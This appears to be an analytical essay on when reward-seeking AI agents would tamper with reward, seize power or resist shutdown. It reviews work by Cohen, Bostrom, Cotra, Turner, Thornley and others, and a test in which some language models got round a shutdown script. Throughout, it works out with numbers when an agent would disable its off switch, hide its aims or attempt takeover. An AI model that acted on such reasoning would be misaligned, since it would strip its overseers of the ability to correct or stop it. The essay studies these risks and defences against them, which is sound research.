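Only the agent with γ = 0 gains nothing from guarding its reward. At γ = 0.5 the gain is so small that a real agent might ignore it or be put off by the slightest drawback. At γ = 0.999, guarding makes the agent's expected discounted reward eleven times as large. An agent that weighs all future steps equally expects a total of 100 without guarding, and with guarding its total has no limit.

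This creates a difficulty for the serious version of the theorem, because the hacks it covers take time. Bribing a programmer takes at least hours, and an agent that cares only about its present step wouldn't start. In the earlier table, an agent would walk ten steps to a permanent switch only if γ was at least 0.978. If γ is 0.98, the agent expects 40 from honest work and about 41 from walking to a switch that it can make safe on arrival. If the 1 per cent risk remains, it expects only about 27 from the switch and keeps working. So an agent patient enough to walk to the switch won't do so unless it expects to keep the reward.

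The example of the easier copy also assumes that the agent values other copies' reward. An agent that cares only about its own reward would gain nothing from building a more contented copy.

The theorem holds for patient agents in some cases. In the AIXIjs demonstration, nothing on the grid can repair the agent's sensors, so its reward is safe once it changes them. An agent that cares only about the current episode may also have no need to protect its reward if the episode will end before anyone notices the tampering. A superintelligent AI might also hack its reward so thoroughly that nobody could undo it, though people who could still switch off the machine would remain a threat to that reward. Whether wanting to keep receiving reward could lead an agent to seize power depends on what it would have to do to get the reward, and how long that would take.

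An agent with nothing left to gain may still do harm, because if every action is equally good to it, wanting reward gives it no reason to prefer a harmless one. The agents in AIXIjs break ties at random, so an agent in this state would wander. That does no damage on a small grid, but a factory robot that moved at random would be dangerous. An agent could also do a lot of harm on its way to the switch.

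### Reward that an agent can have enough of

The Lebowski theorem would be more reassuring if total reward were limited. In the example, reward has a maximum of 1 per step but no limit on the total, so a longer run of reward is always better. A *satiable* reward does have a limit on the total, rather like hunger, which a person can't go on relieving once it has gone.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built such a reward for agents that solve small grid puzzles. The agent has three needs, for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. Each is a number from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The *drive* D is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75, and the agent's reward at each step is the amount by which D falls. Seeing a new view relieves the first need a little, and picking up a key or opening a door relieves the others. The needs grow slowly at every step, which makes D rise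 and the reward negative. When the rewards for an episode are added up, all the intermediate values cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + ... + (D₍T−1₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

No behaviour can earn a total reward above the starting drive of 0.75, and Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting. Suppose the agent relieves all its needs at once, for a reward of 0.75, and then does nothing. If each need grows by 1/160 a step, the needs take 80 steps to return to 0.5, and by then the agent has lost the 0.75 it gained. Relieving them again only brings its total reward back to 0.75.

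In some runs Metoyer gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero, a form of wireheading. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, with γ at 0.99. In the first task, they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They learned it in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In the second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in none of 20 with it.

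An agent that wanted the most reward would have finished the task as well as pressing the reset. The agents' behaviour therefore doesn't fit the Lebowski theorem, in which an agent finds bliss and stops bothering. Finishing the task gave a reward of up to 1 in addition to the relief. On 200 sampled layouts of each task, Metoyer found that an agent could always get at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and also solving the puzzle. The trained agents got about 0.7 on the first task. The shortest solutions to that task took 9 to 26 steps, well within the agents' effective horizon of 100.

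A wish for present reward doesn't fit the results very well either. A momentary hedonist would press the reset at every step, because the first press gives more reward than anything else within reach and each later one avoids the small loss from growing needs. The agents in the first task pressed it on only 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the settings, while choosing at random among the seven actions would give 14 per cent. This is only weak evidence against a wish for present reward. Once the needs are at zero, the next press is worth at most about 0.002, and at the slower growth rate about 0.0001, which a learning algorithm might well miss.

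The agents' choices were close to random throughout, and nearly all of them had reached the goal at least once by chance. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task beforehand, so most didn't give up something they could already do. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random presses the reset often enough to collect most of the available relief, and that this frequent reward drowns out the rare reward for finishing. He hasn't tested this explanation. He also used a single learning method with one main configuration, and calculated the best possible behaviour after the experiments had finished. The study shows that an algorithm can fail to find the behaviour that its reward favours. We can't infer from it whether an agent wanted present or total reward, because the agents' behaviour matched neither.

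Penalizing the agents for using the reset restored their ability to learn the task. In the main setting for the first puzzle, they learned the task in 1 run of 20 with no penalty, in 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. With the 0.1 penalty, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average, but they also solved the puzzle.

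The cap didn't stop the agents from neglecting the task, but it does limit what a competent reward-seeker would give up to keep its reward switch. If an agent whose three needs were all at 0 lost the reset for ever, each need could rise to 1 at most. The drive would then be at most 3, so the agent would lose no more than 3 units of this reward over any length of time, with or without discounting. But under the ordinary reward of 1 a step, an agent that weighs all future steps equally has an unlimited amount to lose.

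Time scope still affects *when* the agent wants the button. A momentary hedonist wants to press it now. An agent that wants the undiscounted total reward for the episode cares only about its needs at the end, because everything in between cancels out. People could lock the button away for 639 of the 640 steps without reducing that total, provided that they gave it back in time for the last step.

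## Must a reward-seeker care about the distant future to seize power?

An agent that has rigged its own reward may still have to deal with people who want to put the signal right. Most arguments that a reward-seeking AI would try to disempower humanity start from this point. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) gives a compact version, in which an agent takes over the world, secures its position by "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it (read: people)", and can then give itself the maximum reward. With its premise about time added, the argument from reward to takeover runs:

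1. The agent wants reward.
2. Controlling the process that assigns reward would bring the agent more reward than doing its work.
3. If the agent took control, people would try to take it back.
4. The agent cares about the period in which they might try.
5. So the agent will make sure that they can't, by disempowering them if necessary.

Writers rarely state the fourth premise in its own sentence and tend to imply it with a word such as "long-term" or "forever". It can be called the *time premise* because it sets the time scope.

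A momentary hedonist can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion. People who will come tomorrow to repair the signal can't affect its reward now, so it would stop people only if they were reaching for the signal at that very step. How much a discounting agent cares about them depends on its discount factor, γ. If they will arrive in 50 steps, the reward they threaten has 0.5 per cent of its full weight when γ is 0.9 and 61 per cent when γ is 0.99. For an agent that counts reward only until the end of the episode, the time premise holds if people would respond before then. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes such an agent, which values the total reward of one episode of m steps. An agent that weighs every future step equally cares about the people however late they arrive.

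Time also affects the premise that control yields more reward than work. In the earlier example, an attempt that took 100 steps became worthwhile only in episodes of more than 900 steps. If each step lasts a second, 900 steps are fifteen minutes. A reward-seeker therefore need not care about the distant future to seize power, but its time scope must be long compared with the time that seizing power takes.

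### Discounted reward without a discount rate

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers an AI that aims to maximise its time-discounted future reward. The AI takes control of its reward signal and fixes it at the highest value. Whether it would then care about people coming to repair the signal depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.5, a reward twenty steps away has less than a millionth of its full weight, so the AI would rig a signal within reach and ignore the people on their way. If γ is 0.99999, it would care about them a great deal.

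The AI's speed matters too. If it takes ten steps a second and γ is 0.999, its effective horizon is 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. If people needed an hour to notice the tampering, they would arrive after 36,000 steps, when reward counts for practically nothing. For an effective horizon of an hour, the AI would need a γ of about 0.99997. For a given γ, a faster AI has a shorter horizon in clock time, and it spends more steps on anything that has to happen at human speed, such as persuading officials or building robots. So Bostrom's argument works for a discounting AI only if the seizure of power and the people's response both fall within its horizon, measured in its own steps.

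### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) is mainly about how an agent would come to want control of its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box. Its screen shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, with a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

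The agent has to learn from experience what brings high numbers. Everything it has seen fits with its reward being either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. It could test this by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If it then gets a reward of 1, its reward is not the number on the box. No observation could count against the camera explanation, because every reward arrives through the camera.

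The argument has six assumptions. The table shows what happens to each if the agent is what Cohen calls very myopic, meaning it picks its action "to maximize the very next reward".

| Assumption about the agent | If it wants only the next reward |
|---|---|
| It thinks up explanations of its surroundings at least as well as a person does | Unaffected |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly | Still true, but learning has no benefit, because knowledge pays off later |
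| It has no strong initial bias towards the explanation people intended | Unaffected |
| Testing the explanations costs little | True only if the test itself brings about as much reward as working |
| Its actions are varied enough that some course of action would control the reward | A single action would have to be enough |
| It can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Perhaps, but it has no reason to fight beyond the present step |

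On the last assumption, Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares the people's chances with those of someone playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players.

The agent's long horizon comes from its description as a long-term planner, not from any of the six assumptions. Cohen and colleagues can therefore list myopia as a possible way to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about it.

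A short-sighted agent may never find out about the camera, in which case the argument fails before power comes into it. Suppose that testing the camera explanation means giving up one step of honest work, which would have earned a reward of 0.8, and that the agent thinks the explanation has a 10 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, the agent can get a reward of 1 per step from then on. The test is worth doing if γ is above about 0.976, or if the episode lasts more than 41 steps. An agent that was already sure about the camera would need only a γ above 0.8. Testing where reward comes from therefore also takes some patience, although far less than a takeover that lasts 100 steps.

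### Reward until the end of time

A sufficiently knowledgeable AI might skip the experiment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares such an AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the cub is a grizzly and realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, it loses interest in tricks. The AI's equivalent of the fish is a value in the computer's memory. An AI that understands how its training works may see that each past success ended with a high value in the same memory location, and conclude that writing the value there itself would do just as well.

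Momentary hedonism is enough up to this point, since a bear that wants only the fish in front of it will take the fish. For the argument to reach takeover, the bear must also care whether the trainer comes back. The paper adds this concern for the future by saying that training maximises the sum of rewards "from now to the end of times". An AI with that aim needs electricity and spare parts indefinitely, and it has a reason to prevent people from ever switching off its computer. It might therefore seek control over much of human society and its infrastructure.

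This time scope is much longer than we can assume. Elsewhere the same paper allows that the sum may be discounted, and a discounted sum gives the distant future almost no weight unless γ is very close to 1. Training on separate episodes doesn't count reward beyond each episode. Even if training did count reward forever, the trained system might not. The argument is sound for an AI that weighs the whole future equally, but for any other AI, someone has to show that its time scope is long enough.

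The paper adds that an AI which would lose a fight today has reason to wait for a workable plan and hide its intentions until then. *Open Problems with Myopia* mentions a view of deception as "sacrificing reward now for reward later". This suggests that a short-sighted agent wouldn't deceive, although the post warns that a limited time scope can fail to prevent deception. But hiding doesn't always involve a sacrifice, because the AI earns reward for the good work it does while it waits.

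In the earlier takeover example, honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, and an attempt takes 100 unrewarded steps. Suppose that waiting for 1,000 steps would raise the chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1, an agent with γ at 0.999 values an immediate attempt at 0.814 and a delayed one at 0.835, so it waits. An agent that weighs all steps equally would wait a million steps for one extra percentage point, because waiting loses it a finite amount of reward, while the better odds raise its expected reward at every later step. The most patient agents may therefore give the least warning of a takeover attempt.

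*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an AI that expects developers to replace it may act without being sure that its plan will work. Without any threat of replacement, the agent with γ at 0.999 needs an 88 per cent chance of success before it prefers takeover to doing its job. If it will be replaced in 200 steps and lose all later reward, a 16 per cent chance is enough. The paper suggests that developers could, with great care, fake such a situation to make an AI reveal its aims. This test would not expose a momentary hedonist, because it does not care about reward 200 steps away.

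### From one episode to indefinitely

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) starts from a more realistic picture of training. A company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of task, rewarding it according to human ratings, game scores and similar measures. Cotra expects the training to push Alex towards whatever earns the best ratings, even if that means telling evaluators what they want to hear. She calls this playing the training game. Later, Magma uses a huge number of copies of Alex for research. Technology changes so fast that people lose track of what the copies are doing, and eventually Alex expects more reward from seizing control than from continuing to please its evaluators.

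In Cotra's scenario, Magma trains Alex to maximise the sum of rewards "up to the end of the current episode". Yet the takeover appeals to Alex because it could force its incoming rewards "to be high indefinitely", which extends the period from one episode to an unlimited future. Cotra describes the takeover as a case of Alex generalising well, because it keeps maximising reward in new surroundings. But if Alex learned to maximise reward on the current episode, generalising well would preserve that limit, and Alex would not care about reward after the episode.

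An Alex that cares only about the episode would still play the training game, because flattering an evaluator brings reward before the episode ends. It would attempt takeover only if that could bring reward in time, a possibility that matters more as episodes get longer and AI systems get faster. A momentary Alex would flatter an evaluator who was about to give a rating, but it wouldn't spend an hour preparing a misleading report. An Alex that weighs all future reward equally fits Cotra's story, and so does one that discounts without a cut-off if γ is high enough.

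Cotra's discussion of what "maximise reward" might mean offers a better answer to this difficulty. On one reading, Alex cares about the number that *ultimately* gets recorded for the episode in Magma's datacenter. Magma corrects old rewards when it discovers bad behaviour, so a high number recorded today could become a large negative one next month. An Alex that cared only about this one episode would then have a reason to seize the datacenter and keep defending it long after the episode ended, because the episode's reward could be changed at any later time.

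How far this rescues the argument depends on what exactly Alex cares about. The answer works if Alex cares about the entry in the record. But if Alex cares about the number that the training program used to adjust its weights, later corrections can't change that number, although they may lead to further adjustments. On Cotra's other readings, Alex cares about certain people entering a high number, which it could achieve by taking them hostage, or about certain people believing in the long run that it is doing a good job, which it could achieve by faking their information or interfering with their brains. The last reading already assumes that Alex cares about the long run.

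Cotra also considers what happens if Alex tries to seize power too early and Magma stops it. Magma's obvious response is to give a large negative reward, which she expects to make Alex "more patient and calculating". Alex may well learn to hold back until nobody can catch it, but it could be learning better timing without coming to care about a longer period. An agent that cares only about the current episode also does better if it isn't caught before the episode ends, so its patience would look much the same from the outside as that of an agent with longer-term goals.

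### Long-term planning without reward

Cotra thinks Alex would probably seek control even if it didn't want reward at all, because control would give it long-term freedom, security and resources for whatever else it wanted. This version of the argument doesn't assume that Alex wants reward, but it still assumes that Alex cares about the future.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that the incentive to deceive people and thwart their control arises "not only for RL [reinforcement learning] agents but for long-term planning agents". They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

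This argument covers only long-term planners, so by definition it excludes momentary agents, agents that steeply discount future reward, and agents whose episodes last a few minutes. It may include an agent that cares about one very long episode. A system that plans a year-long building project is a long-term planner by most standards, even if it cares about nothing after the handover, and a year may be plenty of time to seize power.

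The difficulty is deciding where "long-term" begins. As the earlier example showed, the faster an AI can seize power, the shorter the time scope that makes takeover worthwhile. A legal limit on planning horizons that was safe for one generation of systems might therefore be too loose for the next. The proposal partly accounts for this by covering only *sufficiently capable* agents, but capability and time scope would have to be judged together.

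Cohen, Kolt and colleagues think a ban is necessary because tests are unlikely to uncover such agents' dangerous tendencies. The earlier reward switch is consistent with this, since it tempted only short-sighted agents.

### What is left to gain when reward has a maximum

An agent that already gets the highest possible reward can't get more by conquering the world. This looks like a good objection to every reward-based version of the argument, and it applies both when people reward the agent very highly for its work and when the agent has already rigged its reward signal.

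Cotra argues that Magma can't always give Alex the maximum reward for honest work, because better work has to bring more reward or nothing would push Alex to improve. Some gap will therefore remain between the reward for honest work and the reward under full control. Developers could make the gap small and still score good work above bad, for instance by scoring work between 0.98 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a reward of 0.99 for honest work was enough to rule out takeover at every horizon, but that depended on the risk of failure. An agent that was sure of winning would attempt takeover for the extra 0.01 per step if its effective horizon was above about 10,000 steps.

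Cohen and Hutter argue in an article for The Decoder that an agent that has already rigged its signal could always do more to raise the probability of seeing a 1 at every later step, forever. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would therefore outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food.

The reply fits the earlier case of an agent that guards its switch, but that agent gave up nothing by guarding, and an agent that disempowers people may have to give up a lot. Suppose the agent receives 1 unit of reward per step from its rigged signal, and at each step there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that people discover the tampering and end its reward for good. It can remove this risk by disempowering them, but it must go 100 steps without reward to do so. Assume for now that the attempt is certain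 to succeed. The agent should make the attempt if it expects to lose more reward through discovery than it would give up during the attempt.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Expected loss through discovery | Reward given up during the attempt | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0009 | 10 | No |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 63 | No |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 95 | No |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 99.5 | Yes |
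| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 99.95 | Yes |

Up to a point, the expected loss grows with the square of the horizon. With an effective horizon of H steps, there are about H steps at which discovery would matter, and at each of them it would cost the agent about H in future reward. If the risk per step is h, the expected loss is therefore roughly

h × H × H

Setting this equal to the loss of 100 gives an H of about 3,200 steps, the horizon at which security becomes worth a takeover. This is far longer than the attempt but far shorter than the 100,000 steps that people would take on average to discover the tampering. At one extreme, a momentary hedonist has nothing to lose through discovery. At the other, an agent that weighs all steps equally would eventually lose its reward without a takeover but keep it forever with one.

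If the attempt might fail, the agent needs a longer effective horizon to make it worthwhile. With a 10 per cent chance of a failure that ends all reward, it needs a horizon of about 12,000 steps. An agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps needs a 92 per cent chance of success, one with 100,000 steps needs 50 per cent, and one with a million steps needs 9 per cent. The agent that weighs all steps equally would accept any chance of success above zero.

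The agent could also take milder precautions than takeover. If it could cut the risk of discovery to 1 in 10 million per step just by covering its tracks, it would have much less to gain from removing the risk altogether. Even a takeover that was certain to succeed would then be worthwhile only with a horizon above about 32,000 steps. Attacking people would also tend to make them look closely at the agent's reward signal.

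But a rigged signal may keep the reward at 1 while the agent builds its defences, as it did for the agent that guarded its switch. Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on the agent losing no reward by building them, since in their argument it has no better use for spare energy.

Even then, security may have other drawbacks. Defences may use computing power that the agent needs for something else, or developers may have trained it with a small penalty for every unnecessary action. If the agent has to give up some reward at every step for perfect security, the most it would give up is just under 1 per cent of its reward per step with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, 9 per cent with 10,000 steps, and half with 100,000 steps. Since each further defence removes less of the remaining risk than the one before, an agent with any of these horizons would stop adding defences once the next one would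 use up more reward than it protected. An agent would keep adding them, and eventually take the energy that people need for food, only if further defences took away none of its reward or if it weighed every moment of an endless future equally.

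## Would a reward-seeker resist being switched off?

An agent collects no more reward after people switch it off, so it seems that a reward-seeker will try to stay on, even if it has no interest in seizing the process that assigns its reward. This argument works if the agent adds up its rewards, expects them to be positive, and counts the time after shutdown as zero. An agent that calculates its total differently may not mind shutdown, or may even want it.

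### Sums and averages

Suppose people will switch an agent off after either 10 steps or 100 steps, and being off counts as 0.

| What the agent wants | Reward at each step | Result over 10 steps | Result over 100 steps | Life it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.8 | 8 | 80 | Longer |
| Largest sum | −0.2 | −2 | −20 | Shorter |
| Highest average | 0.8 for 10 steps, then 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 | Shorter |

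An agent that wants the highest average over its own life doesn't value a longer life in itself. In the last row, the later steps give less reward than the earlier ones and lower the average. If they gave 0.9 instead of 0.5, the longer life would average 0.89, and the agent would prefer it. But an agent that wants a high long-run average over an endless future has a reason to stay on whenever its rewards are positive, because every step after shutdown counts as 0 and the average falls to 0.

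The past also matters to an agent that averages reward over its whole life. Suppose it has averaged 0.9 per step so far and expects 0.8 per step from now on. Each further step would lower its average, so it would rather stop, even though all its rewards are positive. If it had averaged 0.5 so far, it would want to continue. Past reward doesn't affect whether an agent that wants the largest total would rather continue.

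How much an agent that adds up positive rewards will do to stay on depends on its time scope. Suppose work gives a reward of 0.8 a step and people plan to switch the agent off in 10 steps. The agent can permanently prevent this by disabling the switch now, which takes one unrewarded step. A momentary hedonist keeps working. A discounting agent disables the switch if γ is above about 0.835, an effective horizon of about six steps. If the shutdown is 100 steps away, γ has to be above about 0.967, a horizon of about 30 steps. In the earlier example, takeover became worthwhile only at a horizon of about 850 steps, so an agent far too short-sighted to attempt a takeover might still disable its off switch. Resistance is worthwhile at such short horizons here because it takes one step and nobody punishes it.

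### The sign of reward

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied how the range of rewards affects an agent's attitude to its own death. They worked with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its surroundings, and with a simpler version that already knows how its world works. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent will die, after which it would observe nothing and take no actions. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 for ever.

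The agent that knows its world will therefore never choose certain immediate death if no reward is negative and some other action has a value above 0. If all its rewards are negative, it will choose certain death as soon as it can. Martin and colleagues call this surprising because shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't normally change what an agent does. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns 0.8 into −0.2 and 0.3 into −0.7, so the better option is still better. But the value of death stays at 0, which is the lowest possible value when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the highest when they are between −1 and 0.

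Whether rewards are positive or negative matters only relative to the value assigned to being off. If the designers gave the off state its own reward, subtracting 1 from every reward, including that one, wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. Training may not settle how the agent's other rewards compare with being off. If every training episode has the same length, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so two reward-seekers could act alike throughout training and still have opposite attitudes to being switched off.

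An agent that has to learn about its world may also misjudge the danger. AIXI never observes its own death, so each risky step it survives makes it more confident that its world is safe. Suppose an agent starts out equally unsure whether its world is safe or carries a 1 per cent chance of death at every step. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 27 per cent, and after 500 steps less than 1 per cent, even if that is the real one. An agent this confident would see little point in guarding against shutdown. It could still believe that actions it has never tried are deadly, since it learns nothing about their danger by avoiding them.

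Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. These would make an agent want to die, so once it was competent enough it would destroy itself instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They admit that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. Thornley, Roman and colleagues point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an advanced agent could hasten its own shutdown by behaving badly on purpose.

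### Hegesias

The Cyrenaic philosopher Hegesias, who was active around 290 BC, thought the pains of a life outweigh its pleasures. Diogenes Laertius reports that Hegesias's followers considered happiness impossible, because the body suffers a great deal, the soul suffers with it, and bad luck often ruins people's hopes. They aimed to avoid pain instead of pursuing pleasure. According to Cicero, writing more than two centuries later, Hegesias persuaded so many people that death was better than life that the authorities in Alexandria stopped him from teaching.

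Diogenes gives a milder version, in which life is an advantage to fools and a matter of indifference to the wise. But a hedonist who adds up pleasure and pain, counting death as 0, should prefer death if the rest of life contains more pain than pleasure, not be indifferent to it. Indifference fits better if the only aim is to be free of pain, because a painless life and death then achieve it equally well. Another Cyrenaic, Anniceris, denied that pleasure was merely the absence of pain, arguing that death would then be a pleasure.

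Even if Hegesias was right about whole lives, his view doesn't settle whether any particular person is better off dead. A person whose worst pains are over may have a lifetime total below 0 even if the rest of their life will contain much more pleasure than pain. Forward-looking and lifetime hedonists would both want to go on, because the past pains are the same whether they live or die. Similarly, an AI system that had received mostly negative rewards would have no reason to welcome shutdown if it wanted the largest total reward and expected positive rewards from now on.

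### Counting the ways to stay on

Some arguments for resistance to shutdown don't assume that being off is worth 0. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alex Turner and four co-authors consider worlds with a finite number of states, where reward depends on which state the agent is in. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and the agent receives that state's reward at every later step, so raising or lowering all rewards by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best. They ask how often shutdown is the best option when the same rewards are assigned to the states in different ways.

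Suppose an agent can shut down, stay in room A forever or stay in room B forever, and these three states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown gives the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward shuts down in two cases and stays on in four. With 1,000 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 cases. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for chance events and for agents that keep moving between states. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player could end up in thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states make it better to stay alive.

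"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its shutdown result for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. It also proves that keeping more options open tends to be best for every γ from 0 to 1, but only if the options that follow one action include an exact copy of the options that follow another, a condition it describes as hard to satisfy. For γ close to 1, it conjectures that the best behaviour tends to involve accumulating resources at the expense of other agents.

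These results give little reason to expect resistance from an agent with γ near 0. When γ is 0, an agent moves to the next state with the highest reward. Suppose it faces three doors, where one leads to shutdown and the other two each lead to a corridor with 500 rooms. If the reward of every state is drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown is best a third of the time, however many rooms lie beyond the other doors. For an agent that maximizes average reward and can settle only in the rooms or the off state, shutdown is best about once in 1,001 times. If γ is slightly above 0, the rooms matter only when the rewards immediately behind the doors are almost equal. This is consistent with the result for every γ, which guarantees only that the action with more options is best *at least as often* as the other and so allows a tie when γ is 0.

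### From possible agents to trained ones

Counting possible rewards doesn't show which ones a trained system would pursue. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They suppose that training gives the agent no information about situations it never met, so it is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. The agent then reaches a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to places it hasn't seen.

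If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a place the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown worse than going on, provided the discount factor γ is high enough. Since the two versions are equally likely, shutdown is no more likely to be best than the alternative, and each further such place makes it less likely. The proof relies on the agent collecting the reward for being off once and the reward for the other place at every visit. It therefore requires positive rewards as well as patience, as the simple argument from a sum does.

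In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations. His example is coming across somebody's unattended albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have already learned not to steal goats and garden snakes. Similarly, a system that has learned to comply with requests in many situations may well comply with a new request to shut down. Thorstad grants that training may include too little experience of such requests.

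*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises another objection. Suppose developers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will go there, and developers could solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If clever agents would instead see that Dreamland amounts to one state, the number of states is not a good guide to what they would do.

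These are good objections to predicting the behaviour of an agent whose goals are unknown, but they matter little for a reward-seeker, whose goal we already know. If it adds up reward without discounting, expects positive reward per step and assigns zero reward to being off, it has a reason to stay on, no matter how few other states there are. Generalising well would only make it better at recognising that shutdown ends its reward.

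Thorstad also discusses the cooperative answer to the shutdown problem, in which a human request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. His dog wants to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when asked. A request can influence a machine in the same way if it cares about human wishes or about avoiding the harm. A reward-seeker cares about neither, so the request matters to it only if complying brings more reward. Suppose work gives a reward of 0.8 per step, the most that developers can give for shutting down is a single reward of 1, and the agent can refuse without being punished. It will agree to shut down only if its discount factor γ is below 0.2.

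### A test of shutdown in language models

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and went on solving problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was instructed that the shutdown took priority over everything else.

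A model that cared about reward on the current episode could have resisted because the shutdown would stop it from finishing the task. So could a model that wanted no reward and was following its original instruction to solve the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting completely once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. They also stopped when told that developers would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. An agent that wanted reward for itself over many future episodes would have had the most to lose in that case. The result is evidence against such a motive in these models, although a model hiding its motives might also have complied.

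### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the problem that an agent that prefers a longer life has reason to prevent its shutdown, while one that prefers a shorter life has reason to cause it. Thorstad explains that Thornley proved a version of this in 2024 for an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or stop anyone pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably stop others from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. The result applies whether the agent is adding up positive rewards or negative ones.

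Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers the four-step life with more coins when choosing between two four-step lives, but has no preference between a four-step life and an eight-step life, however many coins each contains. Having no preference is different from valuing the two lives equally. If the agent valued an eight-step life with 3 coins exactly as much as a four-step life with 1 coin, it would prefer a four-step life with 2 coins to both. Thornley's agent prefers the four-step life with 2 coins to the one with 1, but has no preference between either of them and the eight-step life, so no single scale of value can represent its preferences.

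Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. They don't expect a deployed agent to choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because in the real world each action available to it would make several lengths of life possible. They argue that, given some further plausible assumptions, the agent would never give up anything to make one length more likely than another, and so would never resist.

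They tested the idea in nine small grids. In their main example, an agent can move up, down, left or right, and the game ends after four moves. If the agent enters a certain square, it presses a button that delays the end by four moves. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The best the agent can do is collect the coin worth 2 if it doesn't press the button, or the coin worth 3 if it does. An agent that maximized the value of its coins would therefore always press the button.

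The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row without being able to tell one game from another. When it collects a coin of value c in game i, its reward is

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is 0.9, N is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose a life of the present length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins it could have collected in a life of this length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short life and a perfect long life worth the same before the first factor is applied. The first factor then favours whichever length the agent has chosen less often. Suppose the agent chose the long life eight times and the short life twice in its first ten games. In game 11, the first factor is 0.9³, or about 0.73, for another long life and 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37, for a short one. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, it does best by choosing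 a length at random and collecting as many coins as possible either way. Thornley and colleagues prove that maximising this reward always involves doing both.

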